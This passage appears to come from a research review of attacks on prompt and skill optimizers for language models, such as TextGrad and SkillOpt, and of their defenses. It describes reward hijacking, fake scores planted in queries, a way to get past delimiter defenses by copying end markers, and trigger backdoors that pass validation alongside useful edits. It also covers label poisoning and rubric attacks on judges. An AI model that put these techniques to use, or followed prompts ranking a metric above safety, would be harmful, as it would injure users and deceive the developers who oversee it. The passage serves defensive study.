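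When all the requests were harmful but the optimizer received honest helpfulness scores, the model became slightly safer, with a ΔASR of −0.02. Since ΔASR uses the peak, all 50 steps had a lower ASR than the starting prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that the optimizer responded to the first batch by instructing the model to put safety first and refuse harmful requests.

Refusing may raise this helpfulness score because, as Zhao and colleagues suspected, the score also rewards safety. The reward model's origins support their suspicion. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built it on a reward model from the Skywork family. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the data behind the first models in that family, about 82,000 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. About 6,700 of the pairs came from WildGuardMix,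 a safety dataset. In these pairs, Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as better when the request was harmful and the answer that complied as better when it was harmless.

To test their suspicion, Zhao and colleagues repeated the run twice, once with the same reward model's correctness score and once with PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, which its developers designed to make a chatbot more helpful. A developer could easily pick either metric for ordinary reasons. ΔASR rose to 0.18 with the correctness score and 0.16 with the Beaver score. The share of harmful answers roughly tripled at its peak, although nobody had tampered with the scoring in either run.

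The safety explanation is plausible but incomplete. The helpfulness and correctness scores come from the same reward model, so the Skywork training data can't by itself explain why only one of them protected the prompt. A more direct test would compare how each metric scores a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. WildGuardMix contains thousands of such pairs. Zhao and colleagues don't report this test, so their explanation rests on three runs. Developers could run the test on their own metric before optimizing, with very little effort.

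### Scoring harm while asking for helpfulness

For the main attack, Zhao and colleagues changed only the score, replacing helpfulness with harmfulness. The optimizer's instructions were still to maximize helpfulness. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.07 to a peak of 0.54, so at the worst step the model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests.

The attack worked almost as well on Trace, with a ΔASR of 0.45. Trace rewrites prompts quite differently from TextGrad, so the weakness does not seem to come from one optimizer's design.

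With GPT-5.1, ΔASR was 0.24, half the effect on GPT-4.1 but still a large change for a model that started at about 1%. The cause of the difference is unclear because GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1 in both roles. It may have kept refusing under prompts that would have worked on GPT-4.1, or it may have written milder prompts. It also had fewer harmful answers to learn from at first. If the training requests resemble the test requests, about half of all batches of ten contain at least one harmful answer when ASR is 0.07, but only about one in ten does when ASR is 0.01. Experiments that changed one role at a time could separate the first two explanations.

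Zhao and colleagues rank manipulated feedback above harmful queries mainly because of the gap between −0.02 and 0.48, which is far too large to be sampling error. But the ranking is less general than it sounds, because it compares a crude query attack with complete control of the score. With the correctness metric, the same crude queries reached 0.18. Zhao and colleagues also ran no honest-score comparison for Trace or GPT-5.1. Later attackers have succeeded under honest scoring by designing the queries more carefully. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), for example, an attacker uses their own optimizer to refine the poisoned tasks.

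The hijacked metric also depended on the harmful queries. If someone attached the same harm score to the bicycle shop's chatbot, nearly every answer about brake pads and refunds would score close to zero, and the optimizer would have almost nothing to learn from. The figure of 0.48 therefore applies to an attacker who controls both the score and the queries, as Zhao and colleagues' threat model for this attack assumes. An attacker who controls only the score would have to reward something that already varies among ordinary answers, such as whether they mention the extended warranty.

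### How the optimizer gets from numbers to a harmful prompt

The optimizer received requests, answers, numbers and an instruction to make the answers more helpful, but no description of the attacker's goal.

An early batch might contain nine refusals, which score near 0, and one detailed answer to a harmful request, which scores near 1. The optimizer model treats the scores as helpfulness ratings, so the simplest explanation is that refusing is unhelpful. It criticizes the refusals and adds a line to the prompt telling the model to answer directly. In the next few batches, the model answers more requests and those answers also score well, which appears to confirm the explanation. Even a batch of ten refusals would support it, because all ten score very low and refusing is the most obvious thing they have in common.

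The optimizer model never has to work out that the score measures harm. Every training query asks for something harmful, so following the user's request almost always means causing harm. A few harmless queries would have distinguished the two. For example, a clear, complete recipe for bread would get a harm score of 0, which is hard to explain if the score measures helpfulness.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that the analogy with gradient methods doesn't accurately explain how optimizers such as TextGrad behave. Gradient methods adjust a model's weights in small steps toward a higher score, and TextGrad's name suggests that it adjusts the prompt the same way. The hijacked run looks more like somebody guessing a rule from marked examples.

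Zhao and colleagues published the prompt as it stood after each of the five passes through the training data. It grew from five words to more than a thousand, and its attitude to refusals went back and forth:

- After the first pass, the prompt already made the metric the only authority on when to refuse.
- After the second, it retreated somewhat. It put factual accuracy ahead of the user's wishes and allowed refusals where a law or platform rule clearly required one.
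- The third version was the harshest. It ranked the score above safety, law and ethics, and treated refusing as a serious failure.
- The fourth and fifth versions brought back refusals for a narrow class of plainly illegal content but still told the model to refuse as little as possible.

The five versions emphasize correctness, completeness and doing exactly what the user asked, and none includes an instruction to cause harm. The third describes the goal as matching an expected output, although the harm score didn't compare answers with any stored text. So the optimizer model described the metric incorrectly but still produced the kind of prompt the attacker wanted. The prompts also contain detailed rules for particular kinds of request, such as those for long passages from copyrighted books or persuasive essays for false claims.

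A developer can read the prompt even when the scores are hard to audit. A careful reader of the first version would have noticed that it put the metric above legal and safety concerns. Such problems might be easy to miss in practice, because most of the text is sensible advice about formatting and accuracy, and parts of the second and fourth versions could pass for a cautious company policy.

The softening after the third pass also raises the question of how the experiment chose which prompts to keep. Zhao and colleagues do not mention a validation gate. A gate that used the hijacked score would probably have made things worse, because it would have kept the most harmful prompt until a more harmful one appeared, but one that used an uncorrupted helpfulness score might have rejected the harmful prompts altogether. The published runs don't show what happens in either case.

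### Forging a score inside the query

In the fake reward attack, the attacker plants imitation scores in the queries. Requests that tend to produce harmful answers get a high fake score, and the rest get a low one. The batch given to the optimizer model then has high numbers beside harmful answers and low numbers beside refusals. A hijacked metric would produce roughly the same pattern, but here the batch also contains the real scores.

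The attacker has to write the fake score before the model answers. If the model then refuses a request that carries a high fake score, the score appears to reward the refusal, and that example works against the attack. The attacker therefore has to probe the system first to find requests that it reliably answers. Zhao and colleagues think a modest number of these would be enough, and that anyone with access to a public chatbot could collect them.

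With the default helpfulness metric, the attack raised ΔASR from −0.02 to 0.23, about half the effect of hijacking the score. One likely reason is that the real scores still favored refusals. Another is that the fake scores go out of date. After the prompt changes, the model may start answering requests it used to refuse, but those requests still carry low fake scores.

The attack did much more damage with the correctness metric, where ΔASR reached 0.48. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the peak ASR of 0.56 was slightly higher than the 0.54 in the hijacked run, but the difference is about six of the 300 test requests and could easily be chance. More importantly, an attacker with no access to the scorer did about as much damage as one who controlled it completely.

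Zhao and colleagues also describe a strong compounding effect between the fake scores and the weaker metric, but the evidence for this is thinner. The correctness metric alone gave 0.18 and the fake scores alone gave 0.23, which add up to 0.41. A single run at 0.48 isn't enough to establish that combining them does more harm than the two separate effects added together.

Real customers don't send only harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues tried a mixture of 10% HarmBench queries and 90% WildGuardMix queries, which they describe as mostly benign. ΔASR was 0.10.

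That description of WildGuardMix is doubtful. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, gives counts showing that about 53% of the training items contain harmful prompts. The test portion is only somewhat more benign. *aiXamine* (2025) used 971 benign prompts from it, or 56% of the original 1,725 items. Unless Zhao and colleagues filtered the data, which they don't mention doing, between 49% and 58% of the queries in this run were harmful. The run's label suggests that only the HarmBench tenth carried fake scores, so the run may still be a fair test of an attacker who controls a tenth of the data. But it is weak evidence about a service like the bicycle shop, where almost nobody asks for anything dangerous.

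Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers might detect the attack from a small drop in the optimized score. The mean helpfulness score fell from 0.61 without the attack to 0.57 in the all-HarmBench run, but only to 0.60 in the mixed run. With the correctness metric, the attack lowered the mean only from 0.55 to 0.54. A developer under attack also has no clean run to compare with. Searching the queries for text that imitates a score would probably be more useful, if the developer's privacy rules allow it.

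### Marking where each query begins and ends

Zhao and colleagues propose a defense against fake rewards called highlighting, which puts a marker before and after each query so that the optimizer model can distinguish the user's text from other text. With these markers, ΔASR fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and peak ASR from 0.30 to 0.15.

To use this defense, the developer only has to control how the software formats each batch. The developer doesn't have to read, filter or label any queries, so the defense suits companies that can't inspect customer data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can put anything inside a query but can't change the formatting or the real scores, so highlighting doesn't help against an attacker who controls the metric.

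The defense also removed only part of the attack's effect. ΔASR was −0.02 without any attack. The attack raised it by 0.25, and the defense cut that increase by 0.16, or roughly two-thirds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defense does not fully prevent the attack. They tested it only with the helpfulness metric, where the attack was weaker, and not with the correctness metric, where developers would need it most.

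The paper calls the defense nearly a "free lunch" because the mean helpfulness score returned to 0.61. But that score came from answers to HarmBench requests, and the first run suggests that good refusals to those requests score well, so it doesn't show that optimization still improves answers to normal questions. The markers seem unlikely to do much harm on normal questions, though someone would have to measure it.

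A more serious weakness is that an attacker who knows the markers can copy them. The attacker can write a fake end marker inside the query and put the fake score after it, so the score appears to be outside the user's text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues had already warned about this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Keegan Hines also co-wrote the prompt-optimization study. The earlier work tested several ways of marking untrusted documents so that a model would not follow instructions hidden in them. Simple markers at the start and end cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-3.5-Turbo by about half, but Hines and colleagues advised against relying on them because an attacker could easily get around them and better methods were available.

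A better method is to replace every space in the untrusted text with a special character and tell the model about it. This reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to about 3% on the same model. An attacker can't escape by adding an end marker, because the special character appears throughout the text. Developers can also choose a character that ordinary text never contains and delete any copies an attacker supplies. Nobody seems to have tried this on a prompt optimizer.

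*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar defense at Google, which inserted a special marker after every eight characters of an untrusted email. It worked mainly because the markers broke up the wording of the attack, so the model was less likely to recognize it as an instruction. Zhao and colleagues' markers leave the fake score in one piece, so they can't have this effect and depend entirely on the optimizer model respecting the boundary.

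The attack in the highlighting test was also fixed in advance, and many defenses look good against fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites two earlier studies of attackers who could adjust their methods. The attackers got past 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in one study and all eight defenses tested in the other. The ΔASR of 0.07 is therefore best treated as the result against an attacker who doesn't know about the markers.

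### Single runs and peak values

Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once because full optimization runs are expensive, which they list as a limitation. They tried to limit randomness through the model's settings, but some remained. Nine of the ten runs began with GPT-4.1 and the same five-word prompt, yet their starting ASR was 0.07 in some and 0.08 in others.

A difference that small matters only because a slightly different answer in an early batch can lead to a different edit, after which the prompts may diverge. Nobody knows how much the results would vary across repeated runs. Koh and colleagues repeated their own experiments three times, and one test with a modified optimizer produced a working backdoor once and none the other two times.

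The largest effects still seem reliable. Hijacking the score gave 0.48 with one optimizer and 0.45 with another, while the unmanipulated helpfulness score gave a value below zero. The smaller differences are much less reliable. Single runs don't justify concluding that the correctness metric (0.18) is more dangerous than the Beaver metric (0.16).

Using the peak ASR also biases ΔASR upward. If a model's true ASR stayed at 0.07, each measurement on 300 test requests would have a standard error of about 0.015. If the errors at the 50 steps were independent, the highest measurement would average around 0.10, giving a ΔASR of about 0.03. The real bias is probably smaller, because Zhao and colleagues used the same test requests at every step. This bias is trivial next to 0.48 but could account for a noticeable part of the 0.07 that remained under the highlighting defense.

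The peak may also have been very short. In the Trace run, the mean harm score was 0.08, the same as at the start, and with GPT-5.1 it rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. In all three hijacked runs, the starting harm score equals the starting ASR to two decimal places, so the two probably measure nearly the same thing. If so, ASR can't have been 0.5 or higher for more than about eight of the Trace run's 50 steps, even if it was zero the rest of the time. With GPT-5.1, it can't have been near its peak of 0.24 for more than about five steps. With TextGrad and GPT-4.1, the mean harm score rose to 0.18, so the harmful behavior could have lasted longer.

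If the peak is short, a developer who stops at an arbitrary step faces a much lower risk than ΔASR suggests. The peak's length makes little difference if the developer instead picks the highest-scoring prompt from the whole run. When the score is a harm score, that developer will tend to select a prompt from the peak, however short it was.

The second measure, % ASR+, was supposed to capture momentum. Zhao and colleagues report an "overwhelming increase" in it under the hijacked metric, where it reached 0.59. But it was also 0.59 with the unmanipulated correctness score, and it was lower in the successful fake reward attack (0.44) than in the run where the model became safer (0.49). The measure counts how often ASR rises, not by how much. If a model's ASR jumps from 0.07 to 0.54 in one step and then fluctuates, it will rise in about half of the steps, and the same is true if it fluctuates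 around 0.07 throughout.

The harm measurements may also be inflated. The matching starting values suggest that the hijacked score and the reported ASR come from the same classifier. If so, some of the increase could come from harmless answers that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. In the tests reported in *WildGuard*, this classifier did fairly well on answers to HarmBench requests and much worse on other material. Classifier error is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the published prompts directly tell the model not to refuse.

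### Evidence from other optimizers and models

No direct replication of these experiments seems to exist. The closest study, *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), gave three other optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA) a harm score as feedback. It aimed to find safety failures before attackers do and did not try to disguise the score as something else. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 1. The optimizers worked with 150 requests from two collections of harmful questions.

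| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

The average danger score rose in all 12 combinations. This result fills one of the main gaps in Zhao and colleagues' work, which covers only OpenAI models. It also shows that an optimizer may need far fewer than 50 steps, since SIMBA had at most four.

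The models differed widely. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, went from mostly refusing to mostly complying, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below 0.35 under every optimizer. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, but only because it started so high. That may be because the starting prompt already told the models to always answer the question. SIMBA did the most damage to every model. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second, but in their results MIPROv2 did more damage than GEPA on two of the four models.

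These numbers can't be compared directly with ΔASR because they are average ratings from a judge, whereas ASR is the share of answers that a classifier marks as harmful. As in the hijacked runs, the study reported scores from the same judge whose score the optimizers were raising. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 ratings by hand and agreed with them, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small. They too used a single random seed.

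The study also did not run the optimizers with an honest goal. Zhao and colleagues' correctness run showed that harmful answers can become more common even when nobody has tampered with the score, so some of the increase in Shamsi and colleagues' table might also have appeared with an ordinary helpfulness metric. Measuring how much a hijacked score adds would require running the same optimizers on the same requests several times with each kind of score.

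## Experiments that corrupt reference answers, labels and tasks

An attacker who can't replace an optimizer's score may still be able to supply some of the reference answers used to compute it. Koh and colleagues published an attack of this kind on SkillOpt in November 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna both carried out the tasks and proposed edits to the skill.

### From a wrong answer to a rule

The main experiment used SearchQA, a collection of trivia questions paired with search engine snippets. The attacker puts a trigger, a short code in brackets, in front of some questions and replaces their reference answers with the payload, a fixed two-word phrase. If one of these questions asks which novelist a newspaper called the king of the techno-thriller, and the agent correctly answers "Tom Clancy", the scorer marks the answer wrong because it doesn't match the payload. SkillOpt then gives the exchange to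 the optimizer model as a failure to learn from.

One such failure means little, but many of them share the same code and the same expected answer. To become a working backdoor, the pattern has to get through eight stages:

1. The optimizer model notices the link between trigger and payload.
2. It writes an exact rule, which names the trigger or its family and gives the payload word for word.
3. The rule survives merging, where SkillOpt combines proposals and drops duplicates and one-off suggestions.
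4. It survives ranking, where SkillOpt keeps only as many edits as its budget allows (four per step early in a run, two by the end).
5. It enters the candidate skill.
6. The candidate beats the current skill on the validation questions.
7. The rule is still in the skill when the run ends.
8. The agent follows the rule on new questions with the trigger and not on others.

Koh and colleagues poisoned 120 of 400 training questions (30%) and left the validation and test answers clean. In all three runs, the rule got through every stage. Each final skill produced the payload on all 200 test questions with the trigger and on none of the 200 without it.

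The poisoning was almost undetectable from accuracy on clean questions. In the one run with a matching unpoisoned run, the poisoned skill answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly and the unpoisoned skill answered 171. In a separate evaluation, the poisoned skill scored 174 on clean questions and the starting skill scored 156, so the optimization would have looked successful to a developer. Deleting the rule stopped the payload completely and left clean accuracy at 174.

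Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The choice of payload also mattered. In the main experiment the payload repeated part of the trigger, which may have made the rule look like a convention of the dataset. Koh and colleagues also tried three combinations, nine runs in total, in which the payload was an unrelated label. Only one run ended with an exact rule in the final skill. Most of the others kept a vague rule about the trigger and lost the payload.

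Every payload was a harmless string, although it replaced the correct answer. So the experiments don't show that an optimizer model would write down a rule for leaking data or giving dangerous advice. Safety training or safety checks might prevent that. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier attacks on two other skill-learning systems, in 36 attempts. The systems rejected 24 attempts as unsafe, kept only part of the intended behavior in nine, and produced a complete malicious skill in three.

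### How a useful edit carries a bad one

The backdoor rule couldn't improve the validation score, because none of the validation questions contained the trigger. The main attack still succeeded, even though SkillOpt's validation gate rejects ties.

This happens because SkillOpt tests a candidate as a whole. If a step adds one useful edit and one backdoor, the useful edit raises the score and the gate accepts both. Koh and colleagues call this the carrier effect. To measure it, they first removed wording from the backdoor rule that affected the style of ordinary answers. They then added the rule and a useful edit to the starting skill, separately and together, and evaluated each version ten times.

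| Skill | Mean validation score | Passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| With backdoor | 0.1700 | 3 of 10 |
| With useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
| With both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

The scores are low because the 40 validation questions were ones the starting skill answered inconsistently. The useful edit told the agent to work out what kind of answer the question called for and give the shortest supported phrase. Adding this edit to the skill with the backdoor raised the score by about eight questions, while adding the backdoor to the skill with the useful edit raised it by a fifth of a question, which is noise. The effect was smaller but still clear when the useful edits came from a real optimization step. Those edits raised the backdoored skill's pass rate from five in ten to nine in ten.

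In the table, the unchanged starting skill beat the gate's threshold three times out of ten because the model's answers vary between evaluations. A backdoor that doesn't affect the score can therefore also pass on its own by luck. These 40 questions exaggerate the risk, but a 40-step run gives such a backdoor many opportunities to pass.

Koh and colleagues propose that, before accepting a candidate, the developer remove each edit in turn and check whether the score falls. In the example, removing the useful edit would lower the score by about eight questions, while removing the backdoor would not measurably lower it.

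Nobody has tested this defense on SkillOpt yet, but it would probably add little work. Only candidates that have already passed the gate need the extra check, and Yang and colleagues found that their optimized skills contained only one to four accepted edits. The harder problem is telling a backdoor from a legitimate rule for a rare case. A rule about leap years might also leave every validation answer unchanged, in which case automatic removal would delete it. Having a person read the edits that don't change any validation answers would probably be better, since there should be few of them.

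### When the validation answers are poisoned too

Testing edits one at a time can backfire if the attacker has also poisoned the validation answers. Koh and colleagues compared four runs, poisoning 10 of 100 training answers in every run but varying the number of poisoned validation answers (0, 5, 10 or 20 of 100).

In the run with clean validation answers, the optimizer model repeatedly wrote an exact rule, but no candidate containing it beat the current skill. In the other three runs, a candidate with the rule did, and the rule stayed until the end. Each level had only one run, which is too few to estimate the odds of success.

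In the run with ten poisoned validation answers, the winning candidate scored 0.77 against 0.70 for the current skill. It matched all 10 poisoned answers and got 67 of the 90 clean questions right, which makes 77 out of 100. The current skill probably matched none of the poisoned answers, since it had no rule for producing the payload. If so, all of its 70 correct answers were on clean questions, where it did better than the candidate:

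| | Poisoned answers matched | Clean questions correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current skill (assumed split) | 0 of 10 | 70 of 90 (78%) | 70 |
| Poisoned candidate | 10 of 10 | 67 of 90 (74%) | 77 |

On this assumption, the gate replaced a better skill with a worse one. By the selection arithmetic given earlier, someone who controls 10% of the marks can overturn a lead of up to about 11 points, and the better skill led by only about three. If the developer then tested the edits one at a time, removing the backdoor would lower the score by about ten questions, so the backdoor would look like one of the most valuable edits in the skill.

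Poisoning 20 validation answers lowered the starting skill's score from 0.67 to 0.50, because the scorer marks every honest answer to a poisoned question wrong. But by the end, the best scores in the four runs were all between 0.76 and 0.80, so a developer who saw only one run would have had little reason to suspect poisoning.

### Why the attack failed on spreadsheets

Koh and colleagues also attacked SkillOpt on SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits a workbook according to written instructions. In the poisoned tasks, the reference workbook has a fixed phrase in an extra cell. The agent has to complete the original task and fill in that cell.

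They poisoned 20 of 80 training tasks in three runs, and in another three they also poisoned 10 of the 40 validation tasks. None of the six final skills contained an exact rule. They tested the skills from the first three runs on 120 new tasks with the trigger, and the payload never appeared. In an early test, the backdoor seemed to work because the agent had found the target phrase in the experiment's files. The effect disappeared when each test ran in an isolated workspace.

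The optimizer model had the information it needed to write the exact rule, because the trigger, the phrase and the cell appeared in all 144 groups of task records that included poisoned tasks. But SkillOpt instructs the model to propose general edits and not to hardcode task-specific values such as cell addresses. In three sampled groups, the model wrote no exact rule. When Koh and colleagues added an exception to this instruction for values that recur across workbooks, the model wrote the exact rule in all three.

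A second obstacle appeared once the exception was in place. The table shows how often the exact rule reached each stage over the eight steps of a run.

| Run | Proposed | Survived merging | Survived ranking | In the candidate | In the final skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Yes |

In runs 1 and 2, ranking removed the rule every time. The ranking instructions favor general principles, and the budget had room for only a few edits. In run 3, the optimizer model proposed the rule far less often, but the rule got in because SkillOpt skips ranking when the proposals already fit the budget. The final skill from run 3 produced the payload on 32 of 40 workbooks with the trigger and none of the 40 without it. In 21 of those 32 cases, the agent also completed the original task.

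Koh and colleagues then restored a rule that ranking had removed from the candidate in run 1. The candidate scored 0.70 against the current skill's 0.45, so the gate would have accepted it. The restored rule produced the payload on all ten poisoned tasks in the validation set.

Neither obstacle was designed as a defense. The SearchQA optimizer has nearly the same instruction to keep edits general, but exact rules still survived there.

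The spreadsheet runs also differed from the SearchQA runs in more than task complexity, so they don't show that complicated tasks are safer. They had eight steps instead of 40, 20 poisoned tasks instead of 120, and SkillOpt's slow update turned off. In a slow update, which happens at the end of each pass through the data, SkillOpt reruns some training tasks with the old and new skills and writes longer-term lessons into a protected section. Poisoned questions would look like persistent failures until the skill contained the rule, so a slow update would naturally try to address them. In two of the three successful SearchQA runs, the slow update had written the backdoor.

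The failed attack may still have lowered performance on ordinary tasks. The poisoned skills completed 76 of 120 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 88 for the unpoisoned ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How a few bad labels become a general rule

On an ordinary test, a wrong reference answer affects one mark. During optimization, it can also shape the edits that the optimizer model proposes and help a bad candidate pass the gate. The resulting rule then applies to every later input it covers. For example, if a few of the bicycle shop's reference answers gave the wrong refund period, the optimizer might add that period to the prompt, and every customer who asked about refunds would get the wrong answer. This could happen without an attacker, through a repeated clerical error. Wrong labels can also corrupt an LLM judge that learns from them, and the error then affects every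 score the judge gives.

Koh and colleagues varied the size of the SearchQA training set and the share of poisoned answers, with one run for each combination. Five poisoned answers were enough to get an exact rule into the best skill with either 50 or 100 training questions. More poisoned answers did not always work, since the runs with 10 out of 100 and 20 out of 200 failed. All eight runs with 20% or 30% poisoned answers succeeded. With two poisoned answers out of 50, the optimizer model identified the link but never wrote the exact rule, so a single bad label probably has little effect in most cases.

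A rule can also cover more cases than the labels that produced it. Every poisoned question in the main experiment had the same code, made up of a name and a number. When the name stayed the same but the number changed, one of the three final skills still produced the payload on every question, another on about half to two-thirds of them, and the third almost never. None of the skills produced the payload when the name was different. The optimizer model determined how broad the rule was, and the attacker had no direct control over that.

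A backdoor in the protected section is particularly durable because the edits SkillOpt makes at each step can't change that section. But a developer can read it. The three final skills were between 629 and 1,562 words long, and the backdoors were in plain English. Once found, a backdoor can be removed by deleting a few lines.

### Earlier attacks on human preference labels

Researchers had already studied bad labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model's weights are then adjusted so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

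*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal was a model that would answer any harmful request containing the trigger. Flipping 212 labels, or 0.5% of the data, cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 73% to 42.5%, but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

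Getting the backdoor into the final language model was much harder and required corrupting about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't label the answers the model writes in the final stage of training, because the reward model scores those. Corrupting 3% was enough for an attack on a single harmful topic, and for a general attack when the final stage made two passes through the data instead of one.

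Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model's answers longer and therefore more expensive. They flipped 5% of the labels, chosen to encourage length without doing much harm to safety training. The resulting model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one in 73.10% of comparisons, against 57.09% when they flipped the same number of labels at random from pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer. The share of harmful answers rose modestly, from 7.41% to 9.90%.

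Researchers have since looked for training methods that tolerate bad labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or close to a tie, and adjusts training accordingly. In tests on a small model with 5% to 30% of labels flipped at random, it did better than the competing methods at every flip rate. It may do worse against deliberate flips, since the flips Wang and colleagues chose had a much larger effect than random ones.

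The percentages needed to poison a skill and a reward model look similar, but the absolute numbers are very different. Prompt optimization uses small datasets, so 5% can mean five labels, which a single contributor could easily supply, instead of 2,100.

### Attacks that leave the scoring honest

Attacks with carefully designed tasks suggest that an attacker can succeed without corrupting the feedback, so protecting scores and reference answers may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' results, which came from less carefully designed harmful queries, seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because the queries alone made their model slightly safer under an honest helpfulness score.

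*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* describes BadEvolve, an attack in which the attacker rehearses on their own copy of the system, then adds 20 poisoned tasks to a set of 40 or 50. In the main version, the attacker wants the agent to add an extra output when a trigger appears and still complete the task correctly. The poisoned tasks keep their correct reference answers, so the attack does not corrupt the scoring. Across four skill-learning systems and three benchmarks, the attack success rate averaged 79.6% and never fell below 59.3%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

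These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because an uncorrupted score discourages only the behavior it measures. A correctness score isn't affected by an extra line next to a correct answer, and BadEvolve's attacker can exploit that without manipulating the score.

In a second version of BadEvolve, the attacker also corrupts the reference answers to make the agent answer wrongly when the trigger appears. On questions about Wikipedia tables, with the model Kimi-K2.5 and the skill-learning system A-Evolve, this attack turned 80.0% of otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. The version with honest scoring had a higher success rate in the same setting, 98.7%, but making an agent fail is a harder goal in a system that selects for correct answers.

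BadEvolve reached 100% on SpreadsheetBench with SkillOpt, where Koh and colleagues' attack had failed completely. Several differences between the experiments could help explain these results. BadEvolve's tasks told the agent what to do, so the behavior appeared in successful runs, whereas Koh and colleagues' attacker could only cause honest work to be marked wrong. The agents also used different models. The most important difference may be the gate. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* describes a gate that accepts ties, and it cites a workshop paper by Rao and Kalluru for SkillOpt instead of the paper by Yang and colleagues. If the gate accepts ties, a backdoor that doesn't affect the validation score can pass without being combined with a useful edit.

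Results also conflict for an attack in which the attacker can only submit queries. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) reports success rates between 31.7% and 61.7% on SpreadsheetBench with SkillOpt, depending on the model. Koh and colleagues ran a version of this attack for comparison, and it succeeded 0 times out of 120. Their version seems to have been considerably weaker, because it made a direct request and left out other parts of the original design. When Luo and colleagues simplified their attack on SkillOpt, its average success rate across three benchmarks fell from 45.6% to 20.6% in one variant and 6.1% in another.

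Zhang and colleagues went further and used only real, successful runs. Their attacker finds a habit that is right for certain tasks and selects successful examples of it, so that the system learns to apply the habit to tasks it doesn't suit. They report an attack success rate of 95.71%. All the scores are true, but the attacker also attaches notes that credit the habit for each success. These notes are a kind of textual feedback, so the feedback is not entirely honest.

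The attacker can also bypass scoring if several organizations optimize a prompt together. Each one improves the prompt on its own private data, and a central server merges the results into a shared version. *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with two honest participants and one attacker, who submitted prompts designed to cause subtle mistakes. Across three models and five benchmarks, the shared prompt's accuracy fell by an average of about 22 points compared with a run without an attacker, with losses ranging from 3 to 63 points. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 72% to 17%, which is worse than random guessing.

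This attacker writes part of the prompt directly, which gives them much more power than adding tasks to a dataset would. Liao and colleagues describe a server that screens the submitted prompts for suspicious text, merges them and distributes the result. A validation gate with trusted questions would probably have stopped a prompt that lost 55 points, but it might not stop a backdoored prompt that misbehaves only when a trigger appears.

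Text screening did not work reliably. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of competition math problems, accuracy under attack fell from 44% to 27% after the server added a detector called DataSentinel. Liao and colleagues had more success rewriting the merged prompt to keep it close to the original task description. This cut the average loss from about 22 points to about 6, but on one benchmark Qwen3-32B did worse with the defense than without it.

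## Experiments on corrupted and easily fooled LLM judges

Many developers score support chats or summaries with an LLM judge instead of reference answers. A judge can fail in three ways, each with different remedies. Someone may edit its rubric, which a developer can at least read. Someone may poison its training data, which leaves the fault hidden in the weights. Or the outputs may fool a judge that nobody has tampered with.

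*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863 screened. It classes poisoned data and altered rubrics as training-time attacks, and deceptive outputs as inference-time attacks, which happen while the judge is in use. Altered rubrics are an odd fit for the training-time category, because editing a rubric changes no weights.

### Editing the rubric

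In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can edit a judge's rubric but can't change the judge or the answers it compares. The judge, Qwen3-14B, picks the better of two answers, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with human labels. The attacker wants the judge to keep its accuracy on one collection of pairs, the benchmark, and lose it on another, the target.

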